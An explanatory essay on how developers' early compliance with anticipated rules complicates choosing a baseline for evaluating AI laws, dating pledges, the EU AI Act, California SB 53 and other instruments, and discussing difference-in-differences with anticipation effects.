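# Anticipatory compliance and the baseline for evaluating AI regulation

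## Why AI laws have no clear "before"

Anticipatory compliance means changing behavior to meet a coming rule before it becomes binding. A company that expects a testing requirement, for example, may start testing a year early to spread the cost or avoid a scramble. This may benefit the public, but it makes it harder to judge later whether the law worked, because part of the law's effect occurs before the law applies.

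The simplest evaluation of a law compares behaviour before and after it. An evaluator measures what companies did in an earlier period, measures again once the law applies, and treats the difference as the law's effect. The ideal comparison would be with the counterfactual, which is what the companies would have done in the later period if the law had never existed. Nobody can measure that, so the evaluator uses the earlier measurement, called the baseline, in its place. The baseline is a good substitute if the law had not yet affected behaviour when the evaluator took the measurement, and if practice would otherwise have stayed the same or changed in a way the evaluator can project.

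Environmental regulators have long dealt with the difference between the world before a rule and the world without it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) tells its economists to compare the world under a rule with "the way the world would evolve absent the proposed regulation", and warns that a before-and-after comparison is a quite different exercise. The EPA calls this counterfactual the "baseline". Current conditions are only the starting point for projecting it, because technology, prices and consumer habits change without regulation too.

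Both conditions are doubtful for AI. The most important developers are few. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, a think-tank commentary, about five to eight companies fall under California's 2025 law on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft are among them. In California, they answer to the attorney general, who can impose penalties, and to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives their incident reports. In the European Union, they answer to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

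Developers began to act in three ways well before those authorities had any such powers. Some published safety frameworks, which are a developer's own policies on testing for severe risks and responding to them. Many made voluntary commitments to governments, which are public pledges that no law requires a company to make or keep. For example, leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. Some signed codes of practice, which companies can choose to sign to show how they will meet a legal duty.

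The laws that followed look much like developers' early action. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine American, European and industry schemes, lists four requirements common to all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks of each model, and reduce them. Developers may have anticipated the laws, but legislators may also have copied what developers were already doing. CSIS reports that the most demanding state bills failed while bills that mirrored industry practice passed, and Brookings describes much of the California law as a codification of what major companies already claimed to do.

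Lawmakers sometimes base a standard on what companies already do. *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard* (Fraas and Egorenkov, 2018) explains that from 1990 the US Congress had EPA set limits on toxic air pollutants according to the average level of control at the best-performing 12% of sources in an industry. Some plants must therefore have met the standard before it existed, without having to anticipate it. A match between early practice and later law is equally consistent with companies anticipating the law and with lawmakers copying existing practice.

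### Announcement, application, enforcement

A law has three kinds of start date. The announcement date is when the rule, or a firm plan for one, becomes public. A law often has several of these, since companies learn something new from a proposal, a political agreement and a signature. The application date is when a legal duty starts to bind, and the enforcement date is when an authority can first investigate or punish a breach of that duty.

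The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and underlie chatbots, show how far apart a law's drafting, enactment, entry into force and first duties can be. EU legislators were already reworking the draft AI Act in 2023 to deal with generative models, and CSIS dates the Act's enactment to June 2024. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to *Safer and more transparent AI*, a page from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), but model providers' duties did not begin until 2 August 2025. From that day a provider (roughly, a company that puts a model on the EU market under its own name) had to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses building on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models also had to evaluate them for large-scale risks, report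 serious incidents and secure the models against theft.

For another year, the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring these duties. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

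The year in between is hard to classify. The duties were already law, so it was not "before". Yet the European Commission's *General FAQ* promised that if a company had signed the EU code of practice and did not carry out all of it at once, the AI Office would presume good faith and would not treat the commitments as broken. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* also give providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. So in the autumn of 2025, a single company could have one model under the new duties and another that did not have to comply for almost two years.

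At least one developer responded to the AI Act before 2 August 2026, the day fines become possible. The owner of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two image generators, announced their retirement partly "to get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements for the EU AI Act". *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) includes this example from a search for references to the Act on Hugging Face, the largest platform for distributing AI models and datasets. The researchers made the plausible assumption that developers there would react from 2 August, and collected data up to a month after that date.

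That is an anticipation effect, a change in behaviour caused by the expectation of a rule before the rule applies. The term covers anticipatory compliance, such as documenting a model early, but also withdrawing a model, which avoids the need to comply. In both cases, the developer is reacting to knowledge of the plan. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud, 2025) accounts for this by separating the decision to adopt a policy from its implementation. One forum message about two old models is thin evidence about developers in general, but it does show that we cannot safely assume reactions begin on the enforcement date.

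Anticipation does not always push providers towards compliance. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 got two extra years to comply, which gave every provider a reason to release before that date. If some had rushed out poorly documented models that July, a July baseline would have measured unusually poor practice, and the later improvement would have looked bigger than it was.

### Starting too late and starting too early

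In the more familiar case, companies improve early, and an evaluator can either overestimate or underestimate the law's effect. In a hypothetical group of ten developers, two publish safety frameworks when nobody expects a law, seven do just before the law applies, and nine do a year later. Of the five that join the first two before the law applies, three publish because they expect the law and two because large customers have started asking. The last two publish only because the law requires it.

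Without the law there would have been four frameworks, the original two and the two that customers prompted, so the law's effect is five. An evaluator who sets the baseline just before the law applied subtracts seven from nine and reports an effect of two, missing the three developers who adopted frameworks early because of the law. An evaluator who sets it in the quiet period subtracts two from nine and reports seven, crediting the law with the two frameworks that customers prompted.

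A baseline somewhere in the middle would not reliably fix this, because the evaluator can see the counts (two, seven, nine) but not why the five early movers acted. The counts alone are consistent with any effect from two to seven.

Fraas and Egorenkov studied five of the costliest air pollution rules that EPA issued between 1995 and 2000. Their estimates suggest that printing plants and pulp and paper mills made important cuts in toxic emissions after EPA published the final rule but before they had to comply. A baseline taken just before the compliance date would have left those cuts out of the rule's measured effect. In oil refining, pharmaceuticals and wood furniture, however, Fraas and Egorenkov found little or no additional reduction in the same period. Because early cuts vary by industry, evaluators cannot correct for anticipation by adding back a standard amount.

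Using an earlier baseline brings in other causes. American factories had to report their toxic releases publicly from 1988, and the reported total fell by 37% by 1993, before EPA had issued any of the five rules. Publicity, other regulation and ordinary swings in production may each explain some of that decline. Anticipation could also explain some of it, because Congress had ordered the new limits in 1990. Fraas and Egorenkov cite an earlier study by Gray and Shadbegian in which chloroform releases from paper mills fell by 99% in total, much of it before the rule for that industry took effect. The rule's estimated effect could therefore be large or small, depending on the starting year.

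EPA advises its analysts to start the analysis before a rule's effective date if firms are likely to invest or change their behaviour between the final rule and that date. If firms made significant changes even before the rule was final, the analysis may start earlier still, at the formal proposal or at the signing of the underlying statute. An earlier start captures more of the changes firms made because they expected the rule, but it can also attribute to the rule changes they made for other reasons. Analysts have to separate the two, which EPA concedes "will likely be difficult to do".

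AI developers can have reasons other than a particular law for adopting the practices it requires. Brookings expects risk assessments and transparency reports to become routine in procurement, fundraising and acquisitions, which would give companies a commercial motive to have them. Another law can also be the reason. In March 2005, EPA issued a rule on mercury from power plants five days after a rule on other pollutants whose control equipment also captured mercury. EPA counted that captured mercury as a reduction that would have happened anyway, which made its estimate of the mercury rule's own contribution much smaller. In AI, the EU duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and California's governor signed the state's law on 29 September. A developer that published a new framework that autumn may have been responding to either law or to a customer. In the Stable Diffusion announcement,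 the author cited both the AI Act and a wish to tidy up the range of models on offer.

### Documents, practices and harm

All of this assumes that the evaluator knows what to count, and there are at least three candidates. One is a published document, such as a safety framework on a company's website. Another is an internal practice, such as whether staff run the tests that the framework describes and whether a bad result delays a release. A third is a reduction in harm, which is presumably what legislators wanted.

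Evaluators tend to measure what they can get data on. EPA notes that a study of a past rule may track emissions without showing whether anyone's health improved. Studies of AI rules often measure only paperwork, which is even further removed from harm. Harm is especially hard to use as an outcome for frontier models because the California law concerns catastrophes with more than fifty deaths or more than a billion dollars in damage. There might be no such event in the few years before and after the law, whether or not it made anyone safer.

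Early action can change a company's documents without changing anything else. This can be innocent, as when a company writes down what its staff already do. Anthropic, which endorsed the California law, said that the requirements largely matched practices it had already adopted. For a company in that position, a new document need not mean any new testing. Less innocently, a company may adopt policies and review procedures that satisfy a regulator without materially changing its practices or the risks, which researchers who study organisations call symbolic compliance. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical studies, traces the idea to Edelman's work on how American employers responded to anti-discrimination law by building personnel procedures that could become disconnected from any real reform.

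The Hugging Face search covered more than 4.2 million descriptive pages attached to models, datasets and applications. Only 1,394 referred to the AI Act in a relevant way, and 1,129 of those consisted of statements about compliance or responsibility, often a sentence or a short paragraph long. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues observed that such statements focus on who is responsible and seldom explain how anyone complied, which makes it hard to tell whether anyone did. An evaluator who counted them would therefore be measuring declarations rather than compliance.

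Practice can also change without reducing harm, because a developer may test diligently for the wrong danger or the damage may come from another developer's model. Some changes in practice leave no public trace. Under the EU rules, developers give technical documentation to the AI Office on request, while the public gets only the summary of training content. Outsiders trying to reconstruct what developers did before the law are therefore likely to end up with a baseline made mostly of documents. An evaluator can compare a framework's publication date with the dates of the law, but usually only the company knows when its staff began running the tests described in the framework, which may be well before or well after publication.

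## Dating the pledges, laws and enforcement powers

To tell whether a developer acted before or after a law, an evaluator needs a dated list of every law and pledge that might have influenced it. The work is mostly clerical, but a few entries require judgement, and the dates chosen for them can shift a baseline by a year or more.

Each duty should have its own entry, since one law can have half a dozen start dates. The entry records who has the duty, what they must do, and the announcement, application and enforcement dates. These dates should preferably come from the legal text or the body that issued it. Pledges can go in the same list, though they usually have no enforcement date.

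### The pledges

On 21 July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. The law firm Slaughter and May lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their eight promises included having people attack new models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), guarding unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), developing ways to mark AI-generated images and sound, and publishing reports on what significant new models can and cannot do. The agreement gave no regulator the power to punish a company that failed to keep its promises.

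It is clear when the companies signed the pledges, but harder to date when the pledges began to matter. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies were making the commitments immediately. But commitments that mention particular models cover only those more powerful than any released by July 2023, when the leading models included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The promise to report on new models therefore had no practical effect until a company released a more powerful model, and a company with weaker models could keep releasing them without having to report on them.

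Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Their text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), is almost the same as the earlier signatories' text but sets a different threshold. It covers models more powerful than the signing company's own best model, so Cohere's next flagship would be covered even if it were much less powerful than GPT-4. Apple became the sixteenth signatory on 26 July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

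Both 2023 texts also state that the companies intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", but neither specifies which country's regulations would count or who would decide that the issues were the same. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*, took the clause to refer to US federal regulation. On a broader reading, the European duties of August 2025 or the Californian ones of January 2026 could have ended parts of the pledge. If a company stops publishing some kind of report in 2026, an evaluator therefore has to consider whether it is breaking a promise or believes that the promise has expired.

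Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) sorted models by level of danger, set stricter safeguards for each higher level, and committed the company to pausing training if the safeguards were not ready in time. The company's board approved the policy and must approve any changes. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said it adopted the policy "unilaterally" and welcomed the British government's support for such policies.

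The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed on 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the UK and South Korea. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists sixteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute dates to February 2025. The framework would define how much risk is too much and explain how the company would stay below that limit. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below the limit.

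Four more companies had joined by early 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that officials added names in a 7 February 2025 update, but it does not list each company's signing date. A careful evaluator would record those signatures as made between 21 May 2024 and 7 February 2025.

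An archive's status labels can be misleading even when its copy of the text is accurate. AGORA classifies the Seoul commitments as proposed but not yet enacted, whereas AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) classifies the White House pledge as enacted on the day the companies made it, although neither pledge has legal force. Anyone who extracted adoption dates automatically from AGORA would find a date for the White House pledge but none for the Seoul commitments.

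The newest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They agreed to four layers of control over frontier models: internal monitoring of what the models can do, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding. The signatories accepted that it might one day make sense to turn the measures into law, but said they were committing to them regardless.

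The September text had no deadlines. Those came on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

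Evaluators need to check names as well as dates. Stan lists SpaceX among the accord's six companies, while Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) list xAI in *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter. Both names refer to the same signatory, because SpaceX had bought xAI. An evaluator who matched companies by name alone would conclude that one had left and another had joined.

### The laws

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, and the EU's legislators developed the rules for general-purpose models later. News reports sometimes overstated the Act's progress. On 14 June 2023, the magazine that carried Mascellino's report announced that the EU had passed the Act, but the European Parliament had only adopted its position for the final negotiations. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

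The EU AI Act's duties start on different dates. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, bans on eight practices, such as social scoring and scraping the internet for faces, took effect in February 2025, and a ninth ban, covering "nudification" apps among other things, takes effect in December 2026. The rules for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, were due to apply from August 2026, but legislators postponed them shortly beforehand. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for certain high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

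The Commission gained its powers over providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties began. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can demand to evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also punish a provider for refusing a request for information.

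Even so, the Commission had some influence before that date. According to The Next Web, the Commission had sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months, and the company agreed in June 2026, before the Commission could have fined it for refusing. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers before the AI Office, describes supervision in the year before August as very cooperative. In his reading, when the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, it assumed that providers had spent that year drafting their documentation and either signing the code of practice or finding another way to comply. Through the AI Pact, the Commission also officially invites companies to meet the Act's main obligations early.

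The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI appeared in July 2025, a few weeks before the duties it explains took effect. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission set no deadline for signing but asked existing providers to sign before 1 August, so that the AI Office would know who intended to follow the code before the duties applied. The Commission had published its first full list of signatories by 11 August, according to IDPC's *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator. The Commission has since updated the list.

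A version of the list on the European Commission's website names 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and must show another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta declined to sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. All of them still have to obey the Act for any model they place on the EU market. A separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content has more than 180 signatories, so "signed the EU code" is ambiguous unless the entry says which one.

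California's first attempt was SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. He then convened a working group on frontier models, which published its final report in June 2025. The second attempt, SB 53, drew on that report and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, a note from the law firm Skadden by Kumayama, Levi and colleagues. SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU's year without fines, so its application and enforcement dates are the same.

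New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish safety policies and report incidents. It was still a proposal when Kumayama and colleagues wrote about SB 53, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it applies from 1 January 2027. Colorado passed a law in May 2024 aimed at discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced the law in May 2026, so the original duties never applied. The law would be weak evidence about frontier safety testing anyway, because it dealt with discrimination.

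The main entries, side by side:

| Instrument | Who is covered | What they promised or must do | Announced | Applies from | Enforceable from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 7 companies, then 8 more, then Apple | Red-team new models, guard weights, publish reports | 21 July 2023; 12 September 2023; 26 July 2024 | Signing, but model-specific promises only for more powerful models | Never |
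| First safety framework | Anthropic | Match safeguards to a model's danger, or pause | 19 September 2023 | Same day | Never |
| Seoul commitments | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish a safety framework | 21 May 2024 | Signing; frameworks due February 2025 | Never |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | Providers and users of AI systems | Avoid eight practices, later nine | April 2021 (proposal) | February 2025; ninth ban December 2026 | 2 August 2026 for the Commission's wider enforcement |
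| EU AI Act, new general-purpose models | Model providers | Document models; manage the largest risks | During negotiations, after the 2021 proposal | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, models on the market before 2 August 2025 | Model providers | The same | The same | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Providers and users of such systems | Meet safety and documentation rules | April 2021 (proposal) | December 2027; August 2028 in regulated products | With application |
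| EU code of practice | Signatories; xAI for one chapter | Follow agreed ways of meeting the Act | July 2025 | Signing; underlying duties 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026, through the Act |
| California SB 1047 | Developers of the largest models | Take precautions against catastrophic harm | 2024 (bill) | Never: vetoed September 2024 | Never |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Publish a framework, report incidents | June 2025 (working group report); 29 September 2025 (signature) | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
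| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish safety policies, report incidents | December 2025 (signature) | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado AI law | Developers and users of high-risk AI | Guard against discrimination | May 2024 (signature) | Never: replaced May 2026 | Never |
| White House Accord | 6 companies | Internal safety team, outside auditor, board oversight | 29 September 2026; deadlines 3 December 2026 | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Never |

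### Which day counts as the announcement

The announcement column requires the most judgement. A good test is whether a developer could have learned from the document what it would have to do, and had some reason to think the rule would pass. By that test, the EU's ban on social scoring was announced in 2021, and its present duties on general-purpose models were announced during the negotiations that followed. Always entering the earliest possible date would be consistent, but it would date all the EU's rules to April 2021, and nobody could have prepared for the model duties by reading that month's proposal, because it did not set them out.

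SB 53 is harder to date because the bill changed so much in the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists what legislators had cut back since the committee last approved the bill. They had removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the annual revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

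These cuts give different companies different announcement dates. A developer with $2 billion in revenue could expect to publish a framework under both the earlier draft and the final one, so its announcement date is the date of the earlier draft. A developer with $200 million in revenue could expect the same duty until the amendments left it with only lighter obligations. If it wrote a framework that summer, it was anticipating a draft that never became law. A company that began looking for an auditor in mid-2025 was reacting to an audit requirement that the final law does not contain.

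The latest amendments to the bill date from 5 September 2025, and the committee warned that some advocacy groups might not have had time to update their positions. If professional lobbyists had not caught up with the amendments, a framework published in the first days of September was almost certainly a response to an earlier version of the bill or to something else.

Evaluators could treat leaks the same way, provided that each leak has a verifiable date and there is evidence that the companies concerned could have seen it. Leaks to the press matter less for AI pledges, however, because the companies were often involved in drawing them up. According to Stan, the news site Semafor reported the accord's deadlines on 3 December 2026, a few hours before the White House published them. The report was news to the public, but the six companies had already agreed to the deadlines.

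An insider could have learned of a pledge at any time up to its public date, so a useful record also gives the date of the earliest documented meeting or consultation. For the 2023 commitments, that could be the May meeting at the White House with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, mentioned in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). For the EU code, it could be the start of drafting, in which companies took part.

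Some instruments are hard to record because their terms are not public. President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that led to a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models before release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that leading AI companies met officials at the White House that August to settle its terms, which the government did not publish. A month later, a group of AI policy advocates asked the president to release the text (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). An evaluator can record the order and the meeting, but little of what the companies promised. If companies changed their testing that autumn to fit a document outsiders had never seen, the change could easily look spontaneous.

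### Pledges that restate existing practice

Companies were already doing many of the things they promised. In 2023 Slaughter and May pointed out that the seven White House signatories would already be testing their models before release, and that several already published some information about them. Anthropic acknowledged in its own framework that the safeguards for its existing models were its current standards and overlapped heavily with its White House commitments, but it expected the safeguards for more dangerous models to take "intense research and engineering effort".

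The lower tier had already begun by the publication date, 19 September 2023, but the upper tier had not, so it would be wrong to record both as new practice starting that day. For the lower tier, the publication date is the latest possible start date. Statisticians call a start date known only in this way left-censored, and they have standard methods for analysing data that contain such dates. For the upper tier, 19 September is when the company made the promise, and the evaluator needs another source for the date staff put the safeguards in place.

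A single framework can thus need three dates: when work on it began, when the company published it, and when its new measures started. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (Amodei, 2023), Anthropic's chief executive said that he had spent 10–20% of his time on the policy for three months, and that a co-founder had spent half of theirs. If those months ran up to publication, the work began around June 2023, before the White House announced its commitments in July. An evaluator using only the published dates would see that the framework came two months after the commitments, and might easily credit the commitments for it.

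Government may still have played a part. Chief executives were already meeting the president in May, and Amodei called policies like his a "prototype" for regulation, so he clearly had future laws in mind. He also credited the original idea to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation.

Pledges can also restate earlier pledges. The Seoul signatories affirmed eight current best practices, from red-teaming to using AI for "the world's greatest challenges", and these match the eight White House commitments one for one and in the same order. Nine of the original sixteen signatories had already made those promises in 2023. For them, Seoul mainly added the safety framework, with its risk thresholds and deadline. But METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed frameworks before Seoul. The UK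 government allowed for this in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, which says developers are expected to publish frameworks "unless they have already done so".

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 required very little of the three signatories that already had frameworks and a great deal of the thirteen that did not. An evaluator who dates Seoul as a single event should at least separate these two groups. How many of the thirteen kept their promise depends on how compliance is measured, but several signatories had still published no framework when METR compiled *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, its index of these documents.

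### Few months without pressure

With the dates in order, an evaluator can find hardly any quiet period after mid-2023 in which to take a baseline. When the first White House commitments appeared that July, the EU was negotiating the AI Act and China had just released rules for generative AI, as Morrison Foerster noted. In September the White House called the pledges a "bridge to government action" and said it was preparing an executive order, which President Biden signed at the end of October. The order required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, according to CGTN (2026), until President Trump scrapped it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

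By then the AI Act was in force, and the Seoul signatories had a few weeks left to publish their frameworks. That deadline and the EU's first bans both came in February 2025. California's working group reported in June, the EU code appeared in July, the model duties began in August, and Newsom signed SB 53 in September. In May 2026, three companies agreed to give the US government early versions of their models to evaluate, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Trump's order followed in June, the EU's enforcement powers in August and the accord in September. The accord's first deadline falls one day before New York's law applies, so a company that sets up a safety team this December could be responding to either.

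Regulatory pressure also eased at times. Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months, SB 1047 failed, and in 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws. Kumayama and colleagues note that the moratorium failed only a few months before SB 53. A developer planning its safety work in the spring of 2025 could reasonably have expected less American regulation than it had expected a year earlier. The record should therefore include vetoes, repeals and postponements with their dates. If it lists only new rules, a fall in safety work after one of these events will appear to have no cause.

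Setting the baseline before mid-2023 is of limited help. The US Department of Commerce had published voluntary guidance on managing AI risks in January 2023, and the EU's proposal was almost two years old by then. More importantly, there was little relevant practice to measure. No major developer had published a safety framework, so the baseline would be zero for every company.

The pressure also varied by company. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments, the whole EU code and the 2026 accord. Microsoft and Amazon signed all of these except the accord, and Meta signed all except the code. xAI first joined with the Seoul commitments, then accepted one chapter of the code and signed the accord. Companies that did not sign a pledge still faced regulation. Meta is subject to the AI Act even though it did not sign the code, and Alibaba, Baidu and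 DeepSeek have had to consider China's generative AI rules since the summer of 2023.

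## Choosing which event's effect to estimate

"The effect of the law" can mean the effect of deciding on it, applying it or enforcing it. Each effect is the difference between what developers did and what they would have done without that step, so each needs its own baseline.

The effect of the EU's decision to impose duties on new general-purpose models is the difference between what developers did and what they would have done if the EU had never planned the duties. The baseline must come from before developers had reason to expect them. For the effect of application, the comparison is with what developers would have done if the EU had adopted the duties but cancelled them before they began to bind, and the baseline is just before 2 August 2025. For the effect of enforcement, the comparison is with what they would have done if the duties were binding but the Commission never gained the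 power to punish anyone, and the baseline is just before 2 August 2026.

Which effect to estimate depends on who will use the estimate. A government thinking of copying the AI Act mostly needs the effect of the decision, because its own companies would also start preparing once it announced a plan. Legislators considering a delay, like the one the EU gave its high-risk rules, need the effect of application. An official defending the AI Office's inspection budget needs the effect of enforcement.

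Researchers cannot make all of these estimates for every law. California's SB 53 became binding and enforceable on the same day, so comparing practice before and after that day cannot separate the effect of application from that of enforcement. Colorado's AI law never applied, so any effect it had came from the decision.

### Difference-in-differences and its hidden assumption

Difference-in-differences, one of the most common methods for estimating a rule's effect, compares the change in a group subject to the rule with the change in a group that is not. Piccininni and colleagues illustrate it with Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, which only some states expanded.

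Call the share of people with insurance Y₁ before the expansion and Y₂ after it. Let A₂ equal 1 for a state that expanded Medicaid in the second period and 0 for a state that did not, and let E stand for an average. The estimate is:

[E(Y₂ | A₂ = 1) − E(Y₁ | A₂ = 1)] − [E(Y₂ | A₂ = 0) − E(Y₁ | A₂ = 0)]

The first bracket is the change in the states that expanded, and the second is the change in the states that did not. If coverage rose by eight points in the first group and three in the second, the estimate is five points. This is the average effect on the states that expanded if, without the expansion, average coverage in both groups would have changed by the same amount (the parallel trends assumption).

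Textbooks usually add an assumption of no anticipation. Write Y₁(A₂ = 1) for the coverage a state would have in the first period if it went on to expand Medicaid in the second, and Y₁(A₂ = 0) for its first-period coverage if it did not. The usual assumption is that, for the states that did expand:

Y₁(A₂ = 1) = Y₁(A₂ = 0)

Read literally, this equation means only that the future cannot change the past. Piccininni and colleagues point out that standard causal models already guarantee this, so the assumption rules nothing out. Researchers actually worry that people will act on what they expect, as when insurers change their prices now because they expect an expansion next year. An earlier study they cite found signs of this in Pennsylvania, where insurers seem to have adjusted premiums before the federal government approved the state's expansion.

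### Separating the decision from its implementation

The solution that Piccininni and colleagues propose is to give the decision its own variable. P equals 1 if a state plans to adopt the policy and 0 if it does not. Events now happen in the order P, Y₁, A₂, Y₂: the state decides, the researcher takes the first measurement, the state implements the policy, and the researcher measures again. The new no-anticipation assumption is:

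E[Y₁(P = 1) | P = 1] = E[Y₁(P = 0) | P = 1]

In words, among the states that decided to adopt the policy, the decision did not change the first measurement on average. Unlike the usual version, this can be false. For AI, it would be false if developers had started testing their models more carefully because a law was coming.

Suppose it is false, and that the two groups would have followed parallel trends if no state had ever decided on the policy. Suppose also that states always carry out their decisions, and that a decision affects the second measurement only through the policy itself. Piccininni and colleagues prove that the method then gives:

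estimate = effect of implementation − ψ

where ψ = E[Y₁(P = 1) | P = 1] − E[Y₁(P = 0) | P = 1]

The term ψ is the anticipation effect. The first measurement already includes the early change, so subtracting that measurement removes the change from the estimate.

The estimate is therefore too small when people start complying early, and too large when they act against the law's purpose before it applies, which makes ψ negative. Malani and Reif (2015), in *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation*, mention American landowners who killed endangered species on their land before a law could stop development there. An evaluator who counted the animals just before that law applied would have started from an artificially low number.

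Two of the conditions behind this formula are doubtful for AI. Governments do not always carry out their decisions; Colorado, for example, replaced its law. A decision can also have lasting effects that do not depend on the policy. Piccininni and colleagues give the example of an announcement that sets off strikes, which damage the economy whatever the policy does. A developer that hired a testing team because a law was coming might likewise keep much of the team if legislators cancelled the law. The decision would then have a larger effect than the implementation.

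Anticipation does not always bias the estimate. In an example from the same paper, a company has shipped defective cars to certain regions, and the authorities decide to seize them, which takes two days. The news gets out immediately, and drivers stop using the cars. Without the decision, the affected regions would have averaged 15 accidents on the first day. Because drivers have switched to other cars, those regions average 10, the same as everywhere else. On the second day, when the authorities seize the cars, all regions average 8, because reports of the first day's accidents have made drivers more careful.

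Accidents fall by two in both groups, so difference-in-differences gives an effect of zero. This is correct for the seizure, which took away cars that nobody was driving. The estimate is unbiased because the trends needed to be parallel after the announcement, and they were. But without the decision, the affected regions would have had 12 accidents on the second day instead of 8, so the decision reduced accidents by four.

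An evaluator could find the same thing with the EU's model duties. If practice hardly changed after the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, the effect of application might be close to zero even though the decision to adopt them had a large effect. It would then be wrong to report that the law did nothing.

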